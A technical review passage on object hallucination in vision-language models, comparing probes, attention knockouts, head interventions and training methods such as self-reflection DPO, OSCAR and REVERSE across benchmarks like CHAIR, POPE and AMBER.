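The network converts its final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix *W*. Researchers can apply the same matrix to any other hidden state, including the state $h_i$ of a visual token, and see which words it favours:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(W h_i)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) found that these probabilities were higher for real objects than for objects the models had invented.

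In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens come before the text, so this read-out is the same for both prompts and could serve as a neutral standard for comparing captions with answers. Allison Chen and colleagues tested it on captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens gave a randomly chosen real object more support than a randomly chosen invented one 78.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The visual tokens often contain some evidence against an invention. In the remaining fifth of pairs, the invented object got more support, as one would expect if the model sometimes misperceives what is there.

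To find out whether the caption or the yes/no answer follows this signal more closely, researchers would also need the model's yes/no answers about the same objects, along with a set of absent objects that the caption didn't mention. If the invented objects get more support from the visual tokens than equally plausible objects in that set, misperception probably contributed to the inventions.

Jiang and colleagues also edited the visual tokens. They removed the part of each vector that pointed in the direction of an invented object. If *u* is a vector of length one in that direction, removing it from a state *h* gives

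$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Edits of this kind reduced hallucinations by up to 25.7% on COCO images, so at least some of the invented objects depended on something in the visual tokens and not only on the preceding text. Asking a presence question after the same edit would show whether a false "Yes" also depends on something in those tokens.

### Detecting inventions as the model writes

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise inaccurate parts of LLaVA-1.5's captions from its hidden states. They ran captions of 2,000 images through the model with and without the image, and recorded each token's final-layer state in both runs. They labelled the tokens using object detectors. If a sentence mentioned an object that the detectors classified as absent, all its tokens were labelled inaccurate, except those in phrases that named a real object. The classifier, a small network, learned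 to predict these labels from the state with the image, the state without it, or the difference between the two. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the recall that Sun and colleagues report for each class.

| What the classifier received | Tokens classified correctly | F1 for inaccurate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "accurate") | 73% | 0% |
| State without the image | 81% | 63.8% |
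| State with the image | 82% | 66.1% |
| Difference between the two | 86% | 71.7% |

The difference worked best, which fits Sun and colleagues' view that the model invents things when it relies too little on the image. But the state without the image was enough to get about two-thirds of the improvement over always guessing "accurate". They think the classifier had partly learned that later tokens are more often wrong. The classifier may also have used the wording of the caption, which the model wrote with the image as input.

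At one setting, using the classifier to remove suspect sentences cut CHAIR-I from 13.6% to 7.1%, but it also reduced the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 79.5% to 66.3%.

Allison Chen and colleagues examined how far an object's position in the caption explains the success of such signals. They compared seven methods of detecting invented objects in captions written by six models. Two methods use only output token probabilities, and five use hidden states or attention, including the read-out from the visual tokens. Their baseline ranked objects by how late they first appeared in the caption. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen invented object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one.

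| Model | Position in caption | Visual-token read-out | Best of the seven detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4% | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9% | 69.1% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2% | 69.8% | 80.2% |

Position did nearly as well as the best detector in the older LLaVA and InstructBLIP models, and somewhat less well in the newer ones. Zheng and colleagues had found a weaker effect of position, 71% for LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because they also counted later mentions of the same object. The labels came from CHAIR, which makes the scores for Qwen3-VL less certain. In the *CLOSE* check, most of the objects in that model's captions that CHAIR marked as absent from the image were not clear inventions.

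A detector can be as accurate as position alone without relying on position, so Allison Chen and colleagues edited the captions to test whether detectors relied on it. In one version they deleted all the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the caption. In another they replaced those sentences with generic text, which removed their content but left the object roughly where it was. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, position alone accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop in the scores of two attention-based detectors. Both detectors also kept most of their accuracy when the model received a blank grey image with the original caption, so they were mostly not detecting a mismatch between the caption and the image. The accuracy of the visual-token read-out fell to chance or below with the grey image, as expected if it depends on what the image shows.

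The attention-based detectors also failed with prompts to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Invented objects then appeared earlier in the caption, and both detectors did little better than chance. A one-word answer has no early or late objects, so neither detector would be much use for comparing captions with answers.

However, internal states contain information beyond position. Combining all seven detectors with position raised a measure of precision for the larger LLaVA-1.5 from 0.51 to 0.71. Guessing scores 0.23 on this measure.

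Allison Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the inventions, classing them as language-based if the model still predicted the same object word without the real image. For language-based inventions, the five detectors that used the model's internal states clearly beat the two that used output probabilities, but they had no consistent advantage on the rest. Objects that the model misperceives may be hard to detect as inventions because they produce internal states similar to those for real objects. The model might also confirm such objects when asked.

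### Blocking attention to the image

Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats directly in *Intervene-All-Paths*. They used attention knockout, which sets selected attention weights to zero so that one group of tokens cannot receive information from another. In one experiment they blocked information from the visual tokens to the reply tokens, and in the other they blocked it from the visual tokens to the prompt tokens. The POPE figures are for the adversarial questions.

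| Blocked path | LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-I | Qwen-VL-Chat, POPE accuracy | Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 14.6% | 80.5% | 13.5% |
| Image to reply | 79.7% | 32.4% | 80.9% | 48.0% |
| Image to prompt | about 49% | – | about 51% | – |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the models route image information differently for different formats. For a presence question, information passes from the image to the prompt tokens and then to the answer. For a caption, it also has to pass directly from the image to the reply tokens.

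Part of this contrast may follow from how the model generates text. It computes the first word of a reply at the last token of the prompt, before any reply token exists. The first knockout could not have affected a one-word answer if it covered only reply tokens. If the second covered every prompt token, no information about the image could have reached the answer, so accuracy had to fall to chance. Qian and colleagues don't make clear how they treated the last prompt token. The first knockout lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points on all three versions of POPE. That is more than their random sampling of answers would usually produce, so the knockout may have covered that token. Qwen-VL-Chat's changes, between −1.1 and +0.4 points, could easily be chance.

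The second knockout also shows how each model tends to answer without visual evidence. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to about two-thirds of the questions and Qwen-VL-Chat to under a quarter.

The caption results don't depend on the last prompt token. Without direct access to the image, the share of invented objects more than doubled in LLaVA-1.5's captions and more than tripled in Qwen-VL-Chat's. The models evidently keep using the image as they write. But blocking direct access removed information that was preventing errors, so the increase doesn't show that this access causes the models' ordinary inventions. About two-thirds of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were still in the image, so its prompt tokens must have contained a rough summary of it.

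Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, had already found such a summary in InternVL2-76B, a much larger model. They blocked the same two paths while the model captioned 80 COCO photographs. A language model then compared the objects in each altered caption with those in the original. Even small interventions gave an F1 of only about 0.8, because its comparisons were inconsistent.

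Blocking the path from image to reply left F1 at 0.4. The model still named the main objects, but it omitted some details and invented others. In one photograph, it mentioned the cat and the sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste. Blocking the path from image to prompt left F1 at zero, even though the path from image to reply was open. Captions therefore depend on the prompt tokens too, and the two formats differ less than Qian and colleagues' results suggest.

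However, the zero may exaggerate the importance of the prompt tokens. After the knockout, InternVL2 output an apology and a statement that it could not describe images. A knockout can put a model in a state it never normally reaches, and this one may have made the model respond as if the user had supplied no image.

In another experiment, Kaduri and colleagues had the model answer yes/no questions using hidden states from a caption request. They kept the states of the words "describe the image" and of the 5% of visual tokens that received the most attention, and discarded the other visual tokens. The model correctly answered 91.7% of questions about whether an object was present, compared with 98.3% with the whole image. GPT-4 got 90.0% right from the caption alone. These percentages fit a set of 60 questions, which would make the difference between 91.7% and 90.0% a single answer. With only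 the states of the prompt words, the model scored 56.7%, close to guessing. The summary in those states can support a rough caption but apparently not a reliable answer about a particular object.

### Different attention heads for answers and captions

Qian and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible for errors. If *h* is the hidden state before a layer and *H* is what one head adds to it, the head's effect on a word *w* is

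$$\log P(w \mid h + H) - \log P(w \mid h)$$

with the probabilities read out through the output vocabulary. They averaged this effect over correct words and over wrong ones, and ranked the heads by the difference. For POPE, the words were "Yes" and "No". For captions, they were the words for real and invented objects.

In LLaVA-1.5, rankings from two versions of POPE correlated at 0.82, and rankings from POPE questions about COCO and GQA photographs correlated at 0.84. Qian and colleagues also turned POPE into a multiple-choice test that asks which of four objects appears in the image. Rankings from this test correlated with those from the original at only 0.12, even though the images were the same. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation with the original POPE was 0.05 for multiple choice and −0.01 for captions.

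The difference between the caption and POPE rankings may not mean that captions and answers depend on different parts of the network. The multiple-choice questions are also about what is in the image, yet their ranking differed from POPE's almost as much as the caption ranking did. The score measures a head's direct effect on the output, so heads that favour "Yes" may rank differently from heads that favour "B" or "clock" even if they all use the same information about the image. Qian and colleagues themselves link these heads to following the format of the instructions.

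They found a similar split among the heads that attend to the image. They named some objects in the prompt and asked the model to describe others. The heads that attended most accurately to objects named in the prompt were largely different from the heads that attended most accurately to objects named in the caption. This comparison is more relevant to perception because it involves no "Yes" or "No". However, it uses the attention at the object's own word. In a caption, the network computes that attention after choosing the word, so these may not be the heads that led to the choice.

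Changing the heads gives better evidence. AD-HH, an earlier method that Qian and colleagues tested for comparison, suppresses heads that favour text over the image. It cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I from 14.6% to 7.5% and raised accuracy on the multiple-choice test by 3 to 6 points, but changed POPE accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The suppressed heads therefore contribute to invented objects in captions and to some wrong multiple-choice answers about objects, but hardly affect yes/no accuracy.

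In their own method, Qian and colleagues double the output of helpful heads and switch off harmful ones. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I to 7.2% and raised its accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 80.9% to 82.8%. The scores imply that recall rose from about 76% to 79% and the false-alarm rate fell from about 15% to 13%, so the model got better at telling present objects from absent ones. But they chose the heads separately for captions and yes/no questions. Strengthening the heads chosen for yes/no questions and then asking for a caption would show whether one set works for both.

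The method was also tested on Qwen2.5-VL, but only with POPE. On the adversarial questions, the smaller version's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.6%. The scores imply that recall rose from about 76% to 84%, while the false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 11%. Most of the gain probably comes from a greater tendency to answer "Yes".

### What the four readings gain and lose

The visual tokens often contain evidence against an object that the caption invents, which gives some support to the view that answers are truer than captions. Models also still invent some objects when given a grey image, which fits that view's claim that language can override what the model perceives. However, Fu's and Liu's teams found that answers can ignore available evidence too, and none of these studies shows that answers follow the visual tokens more closely than captions do.

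Those who give priority to the caption make no prediction about probes, but the knockouts undermine one reason for dismissing captions, namely that the model is only continuing its own text. They show that the model keeps taking information from the image while it writes.

The two-threshold reading requires a single internal quantity that predicts both the caption and the yes/no answer, and the visual-token read-out is a natural candidate. The AD-HH result doesn't rule this reading out, because suppressing heads that favour text could raise the threshold for mentioning an object in a caption without changing the threshold for a "Yes". The evidence against it would be stronger if the same objects ranked differently in captions than in yes/no answers, but no head study has tested this.

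The strongest evidence for the task-relative reading is the separate heads that attend to the image. The AD-HH results give it some support too, but yes/no questions differed from both captions and multiple-choice questions, so the split was not simply between describing and answering. Kaduri and colleagues provide some evidence against the reading, because they reused caption states for yes/no questions and found that information selected for one task was largely sufficient for the other. A fuller test would train a probe for an object's presence on states from caption requests and apply it to states from presence questions. The direct comparisons of the two formats also need repeating on newer models, because Qian and colleagues ran theirs only on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, both from 2023.

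## Using yes/no answers to correct captions, and the reverse

Researchers can also intervene on a model by training it. Suppose they question LLaVA-1.5 about its own captions, then train it to prefer captions that agree with its answers. If it then invents fewer objects in new photographs, although nobody has told it what any photograph shows, it probably already had some of the information it needed and was not using it in captions. But a model can also invent fewer objects by writing less or by avoiding anything doubtful, so for each result researchers have to check how many real objects the captions still mention.

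### Training a model on its own answers

Han and colleagues did this with 50,000 COCO photographs, ignoring the captions that came with them. The procedure for each photograph has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 writes three detailed descriptions.
2. A program extracts the object nouns and puts each into a template, such as "Is there a knife in the image?"
3. LLaVA-1.5 answers the questions, and the program counts the "No" answers for each description.
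4. For any two descriptions with different counts, the one with fewer "No" answers becomes the preferred description $y^+$ and the other becomes the rejected one $y^-$.

This gave 26,720 pairs. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model's weights to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid v, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v, q)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid v, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid v, q)}\right]\right)$$

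where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The quantity falls when the preferred description gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the original model. If two descriptions of a living room differ mainly in a clock that the model denies, training makes the sentence about the clock less likely. The yes/no answers only decide which description is better, and the model does not train on the presence questions themselves.

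A second set of 19,844 pairs came from existing questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 described the image, then answered the question, and GPT-4 turned the text into yes/no questions about attributes and relations. GPT-4 only rephrased the text, so the judgments about the image still came from LLaVA-1.5.

On AMBER, the share of captions with an invented object (Hal) fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented (CHAIR) fell from 7.8% to 2.0%. The captions still mentioned 50.2% of the annotated objects, compared with 51.4% before. F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 74.7% to 85.2%.

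The starting figures probably make the gains look too large. The original AMBER study published the same CHAIR and F1 for LLaVA-1.5, but Han and colleagues report a Hal of 29.4% and an F1 of 77.7% for the untrained model in their ablations (tests that remove parts of a method). Hal still fell by about two-thirds from that 29.4%.

That is a bigger improvement than you might expect from the answers alone. In same-object tests, LLaVA-1.5 denied 35% to 39% of its inventions by one estimate and about 78% by another. If training had removed only objects the model would deny, CHAIR should have fallen by no more than that share. It fell by about 70% on AMBER and by 90% (from 25.2% to 2.6%) on Object HalBench, a test on COCO photographs. Either the higher estimate is closer to the truth, or the model learned to leave out doubtful objects in general, including some it would have confirmed.

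Counting "No" answers also rewards short descriptions, since a description with fewer objects gives the model fewer chances to answer "No". Two ablations help separate this effect from the information in the answers. In the first, which used only the caption pairs, Han and colleagues ranked descriptions by the share of "No" answers instead of their number. Hal fell to 14.6%, not much worse than the 12.5% from counting, so a preference for short descriptions can't explain most of the gain.

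In the second, the preferred description had to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. The trained model's captions mentioned 57.8% of the annotated objects, more than the original model's, and Hal was 25.9%. Caution alone does not easily explain why the model mentioned more real objects while producing fewer faulty captions. But Hal fell much less, by only 3.5 points from the baseline in the ablations. The rule also discarded 53% of the training pairs, which may account for some of the difference.

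The quality of the answers also mattered. LLaVA-1.5 is less reliable on questions about attributes and relations than on questions about whether objects are present. When Han and colleagues added attribute and relation questions to the caption pairs, Hal rose from 12.5% to 15.2%.

### Tree search with a check against labels

The method of Chen and colleagues, OSCAR, also trains LLaVA-1.5 on preferences between its own descriptions. It grew out of their pilot study, in which training on Qwen3-VL's descriptions lowered the model's POPE score. The captions got worse as well:

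| Training data, 10,000 descriptions | CHAIR | Hal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 31.2 |
| Written by Qwen3-VL | 9.2 | 62.7 |
| Written by LLaVA-1.5 itself | 7.5 | 30.6 |
| Written by LLaVA-1.5 and selected by OSCAR | 4.5 | 15.4 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the doubling of Hal to details that the weaker model cannot see, but caption length probably also contributes. Qwen3-VL's descriptions are more than three times as long as LLaVA-1.5's in the *CLOSE* study, and a model trained on them is likely to write more. If errors are independent, the first two rows correspond to about five and ten object mentions per caption. But length alone would not raise CHAIR, which rose by a fifth. The third row is a useful control for these methods because it shows that training a model on its own captions does almost nothing unless something selects the better ones.

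OSCAR selects them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a partial description, and each step adds a sentence. To decide which branch to extend, the search picks the sentence *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where *s* is the description so far. *Q* is high for sentences that have led to good descriptions. The second term favours sentences that the model considers likely but the search has seldom tried (*N* counts visits and *c* sets the balance). At the end of a branch, the model proposes several new sentences, and each gets a value with two parts:

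- *The sentence check.* This is the probability that the model gives to "No" when asked whether the sentence mentions absent objects.
- *The outcome reward.* The model completes the description. If the result mentions any COCO object that is missing from the photograph's labels, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is a score for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition.

The search passes these values back up the tree, so an early sentence loses value if it tends to lead to inventions later. Training then uses DPO on pairs of the best and worst complete descriptions, and on sentences along the best path paired with their worst alternatives. Each round produces 120,000 pairs, and the improved model generates the pairs for the next round.

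The outcome reward means that OSCAR does not rely on the model's own judgment alone. People supplied the COCO labels, and the check uses the same categories as CHAIR and a similar list of synonyms. An ablation after one round of training shows how much depends on it:

| Parts of the method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.0 | 14.3 | 85.87 |
| Sentence check, no tree search | 46.7 | 13.8 | 86.01 |
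| Sentence check and tree search | 45.6 | 13.5 | 86.00 |
| Outcome reward and tree search | 44.0 | 12.6 | 86.03 |
| All three | 32.0 | 9.7 | 86.04 |

Without labels, the model's judgments of its own sentences lowered CHAIR-S by 3.4 of a possible 17 points. The labels alone did only slightly better, so most of the gain depends on using both. A separate baseline without labels, which used the sentence check but chose descriptions by a simpler search, reached 38.4%, perhaps because it had more rounds of training. If so, the model's own judgments would help more than the ablation suggests.

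Self-checking may have worked better for Han and colleagues because they asked about one named object at a time. OSCAR's check uses a single question about everything in a sentence, so the model has to work out which objects to look for.

After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 27.6%. The 13-billion-parameter version's score fell from 44.8% to 5.4%. The smaller model's CHAIR also fell from 7.6% to 4.5% on AMBER, which has 337 objects, so learning the 80 categories in the labels can't be the whole explanation.

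### Checking phrases while the model writes

Both methods check finished sentences or descriptions and use the results for training. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) built REVERSE, a system that instead checks each phrase as it writes and goes back when something looks wrong.

They added markers to the model's vocabulary, including one that closes a phrase as "confident" and another that closes it as "unconfident". To teach the model to use them, they made false versions of the answers in LLaVA-1.5's training data, using simple rules and GPT-4o-mini. In one example, "a red plastic cup" became "a green glass bottle". The resulting set has 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million false ones. Training skips the words inside the false phrases, so that the model learns to mark such phrases without learning to write them.

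When the trained model finishes a phrase in a caption, the system checks the probability of the "unconfident" marker. This probability is usually low even for false phrases, so the threshold is only 0.003 for LLaVA-1.5. If the probability exceeds the threshold, the system deletes the text back to the last confident phrase, and the model generates a new continuation with more randomness. After ten failed attempts, the system goes back to the end of the previous sentence, and after 50 it stops and flags the caption. It can also list the suspect phrases in the prompt as a hint.

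On COCO photographs, CHAIR-I fell from 15.4% to 10.3% and CHAIR-S from 50.0% to 37.0%. On AMBER, the new training data alone lowered CHAIR from 7.8% to 7.2%, and retrying suspect phrases lowered it further to 6.0%, so most of the gain came from retrying. The hint left CHAIR unchanged but restored some of the real objects that retrying had removed.

The results suggest that a model can learn to detect some of its inventions as it writes them, with the preceding text still in place. They are weaker evidence of what LLaVA-1.5 could detect before this training, because the checker learned from millions of labelled examples rather than the model's own yes/no answers. The checker may also have learned which phrases sound unlikely regardless of the image.

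### Real objects lost for each invention removed

AMBER's scores allow a rough comparison of the methods' drawbacks. If a caption set mentions a share *C* of the annotated objects and has a CHAIR score of *h*, it contains about *Ch*/(1 − *h*) invented objects per annotated object. This is approximate because AMBER averages both scores over captions.

| Per 100 annotated objects | Real objects mentioned | Objects invented |
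|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.4 → 50.2 | 4.3 → 1.0 |
| Self-reflection, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 63.1 → 59.7 | 5.4 → 3.5 |
| OSCAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6 → 45.7 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| OSCAR, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.9 → 47.6 | 3.5 → 1.3 |
| REVERSE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 52.2 | 4.3 → 3.3 |
| REVERSE with a stricter threshold | 51.0 → 26.9 | 4.3 → 1.1 |

Deleting objects from LLaVA-1.5's captions at random would remove about 12 real objects for every invented one. OSCAR is far more selective, losing about two real objects per invention removed in the smaller model. Self-reflection training loses less than one in LLaVA-1.5 and nearly two in LLaVA-NeXT. REVERSE at its usual threshold loses none, but it also removes the fewest inventions.

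In Wu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, the stricter threshold of 0.0003 gave the lowest error rates, with a CHAIR-S of 13.6%. But it removed between seven and eight real objects for each invented one, which is not much better than deleting objects at random, and CHAIR scores don't measure that loss.

REVERSE has a similar effect on questions. HaloQuest is a set of questions about images, some of which assume something false. With REVERSE at the usual threshold, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these rose from 17.1% to 31.8%. Its accuracy on questions whose answers are merely hard to see fell from 39.5% to 31.5%, and then to 18.7% at the stricter threshold. Some of the gain on false-premise questions comes from a second prompt. If the system returned nothing, Wu and colleagues asked the model to point out the false premise or missing information, which hints that the question is faulty.

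Coverage misses some losses of detail because it counts only objects on the annotators' list. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the original LLaVA-1.5 describes a man at a table and adds couches, a bottle, a cup and a backpack, several of them invented. The version trained with OSCAR ends its description with "The scene includes everyday objects and personal items," which can't count as a hallucination but tells the reader almost nothing.

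Han and colleagues also compared captions by length, which limits how much of the gain could come from shorter captions. The trained LLaVA-NeXT's captions at 80% of the maximum length were less likely to contain an invention than the original model's at 40%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still make replies more cautious and less rich.

### Whether better captions bring better answers

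Captions can improve a lot while answers stay the same. Han and colleagues compare their method with several earlier ones on LLaVA-1.5. BPO uses automatically constructed preference pairs. Less-is-more encourages the model to end its captions sooner. RLAIF-V breaks descriptions into claims and uses another model, here the much larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B, to check them.

| Method | CHAIR | Cover | False "Yes" about absent objects | F1, all yes/no questions |
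|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 51.4 | 28.5 | 74.7 |
| BPO | 2.3 | 51.7 | 27.4 | 75.6 |
| Less-is-more | 5.7 | 50.7 | 18.3 | 75.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.0 | 51.4 | 9.6 | 84.5 |
| Self-reflection | 2.0 | 50.2 | 8.3 | 85.2 |

BPO cut CHAIR by 70% without losing coverage, but the model still answered "Yes" for more than a quarter of the absent objects, so the changes to its captions barely affected its answers. REVERSE shows a smaller gap of the same kind between captions and answers. LLaVA-1.5's POPE score stayed at 85.9% and its AMBER F1 slipped from 74.7% to 74.2%. For a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both scores fell slightly. This is less surprising than BPO's result, because going back to rewrite a phrase helps little with a one-word answer, and Wu and colleagues used a much looser threshold for these tests.

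Self-reflection training affected both tasks, but not symmetrically. Training on only the caption pairs raised F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions from 77.7% to 83.3%. Training on only the question-answering pairs raised F1 to 79.9% but made the captions worse, increasing Hal from 29.4% to 33.6%. But adding the question pairs to the caption pairs improved both scores.

These F1 gains do not necessarily mean that the model sees better, since AMBER's scoring favours a model that often says "No". The published scores imply that "No" is correct for about two-thirds of all the yes/no questions. Together with accuracy and F1, this is enough to work out how often a model is right on each kind, and from there its sensitivity $d'$:

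| Model | Right when the answer is "No" | Right when the answer is "Yes" | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, headline baseline | 62% | 91% | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, baseline in the ablations | 70% | 81% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after self-reflection | 85% | 71% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 before OSCAR | 65% | 87% | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 after OSCAR | 74% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before self-reflection | 94% | 55% | 1.7 |
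| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after self-reflection | 95% | 64% | 2.0 |

In LLaVA-1.5, both methods mainly made the model more likely to answer "No". Whether self-reflection also improved its sensitivity depends on which baseline is correct. The shift toward "No" lowered accuracy on questions about relations from 73.9% to 64.5%. OSCAR's results on POPE, where half the objects asked about are present, suggest a similar pattern, as F1 rose only from 85.87% to 86.22% after three rounds.

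So the training seems to have made LLaVA-1.5 more reluctant to assert things in captions, and this seems to have carried over to its answers. This explanation fits the two-threshold reading fairly well, if one round of training can move both thresholds. However, it can't easily explain BPO, which changed the captions but not the false-alarm rate.

The newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, already said "No" too often. Self-reflection made it better at recognising when "Yes" was correct, without making it less accurate on the other questions. Its captions improved less than LLaVA-1.5's. CHAIR fell from 6.3% to 5.0%, and Hal from 26.6% to 25.2%, a difference of about 14 captions out of 1,004. Han and colleagues don't report the model's coverage, so even this small gain could come from shorter captions. A model whose captions contain fewer errors to begin with also has less to learn from its own contradictions.

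### Teaching models to list and locate objects

Another approach is to train the model further on which objects are present and where. Kaul and colleagues train LLaVA-1.5 to list objects as present or absent before it replies. The lists give positions on a three-by-three grid, such as "bottom left", and many of the absent objects are ones that often appear with those in the picture. The model also writes a list at test time, so it effectively answers a series of presence questions before it describes anything.

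The lists raised LLaVA-1.5's average precision on THRONE from 69.9% to 86% or 87%, depending on the labels used, and its recall by about 20 points. No method in the coverage comparison above increased mentions of real objects by nearly as much. F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1% to 86.7%.

LLaVA-1.5's answers improved somewhat even though its POPE score stayed flat. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80 categories in every photograph, its recall stayed at about 86% while its precision rose from 58.7% to 64.5%. False "Yes" answers fell from 60 to 47 per 100 present objects. The older LLaVA-v1.3 gained almost ten points of F1 on POPE, from 73.0% to 82.8%, mostly because it said "Yes" less often. On the full set of questions it overcorrected, and its recall fell from 99.2% to 50.4%.

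The lists come from human labels, so this does not test what the model already knew. Part of the gain in captions may also come from learning which 80 categories COCO's annotators looked for, since THRONE scores captions on the same categories.

Training a model to locate objects does not seem to help by itself. Geigle and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without two kinds of grounding task, which link words to regions of the image. In one, the model receives a phrase such as "the man on the left" and gives the coordinates of a box around him, or receives the box and writes the phrase. In the other, it writes captions that include the coordinates of each object. They repeated the comparison with three language models (Vicuna, Llama-3 and Phi-3-mini) and tested captions and presence questions on COCO and Objects365.

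The grounding tasks had little or no effect on invented objects in captions and little effect on yes/no answers overall. In the Llama-3 version, training on phrases and boxes raised accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions from 75.8% to 79.9% but lowered it on the random questions from 86.9% to 84.1%. A stricter criterion for answering "Yes" would produce this pattern, because false "Yes" answers are most common on the adversarial questions.

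Geigle and colleagues also had the models include coordinates in their captions at test time. This slightly reduced the number of invented objects but made the captions slightly less detailed. In most of the cases they inspected, the model still invented an object and supplied a box for it.

The weaker result may be because these tasks give a model no practice at saying that an object is absent, since a phrase like "the man on the left" always refers to something in the picture. The object lists do give that practice, and they also put the judgment in the text before the caption begins. Kaul and colleagues changed both things at once, so the results above do not show which matters more.
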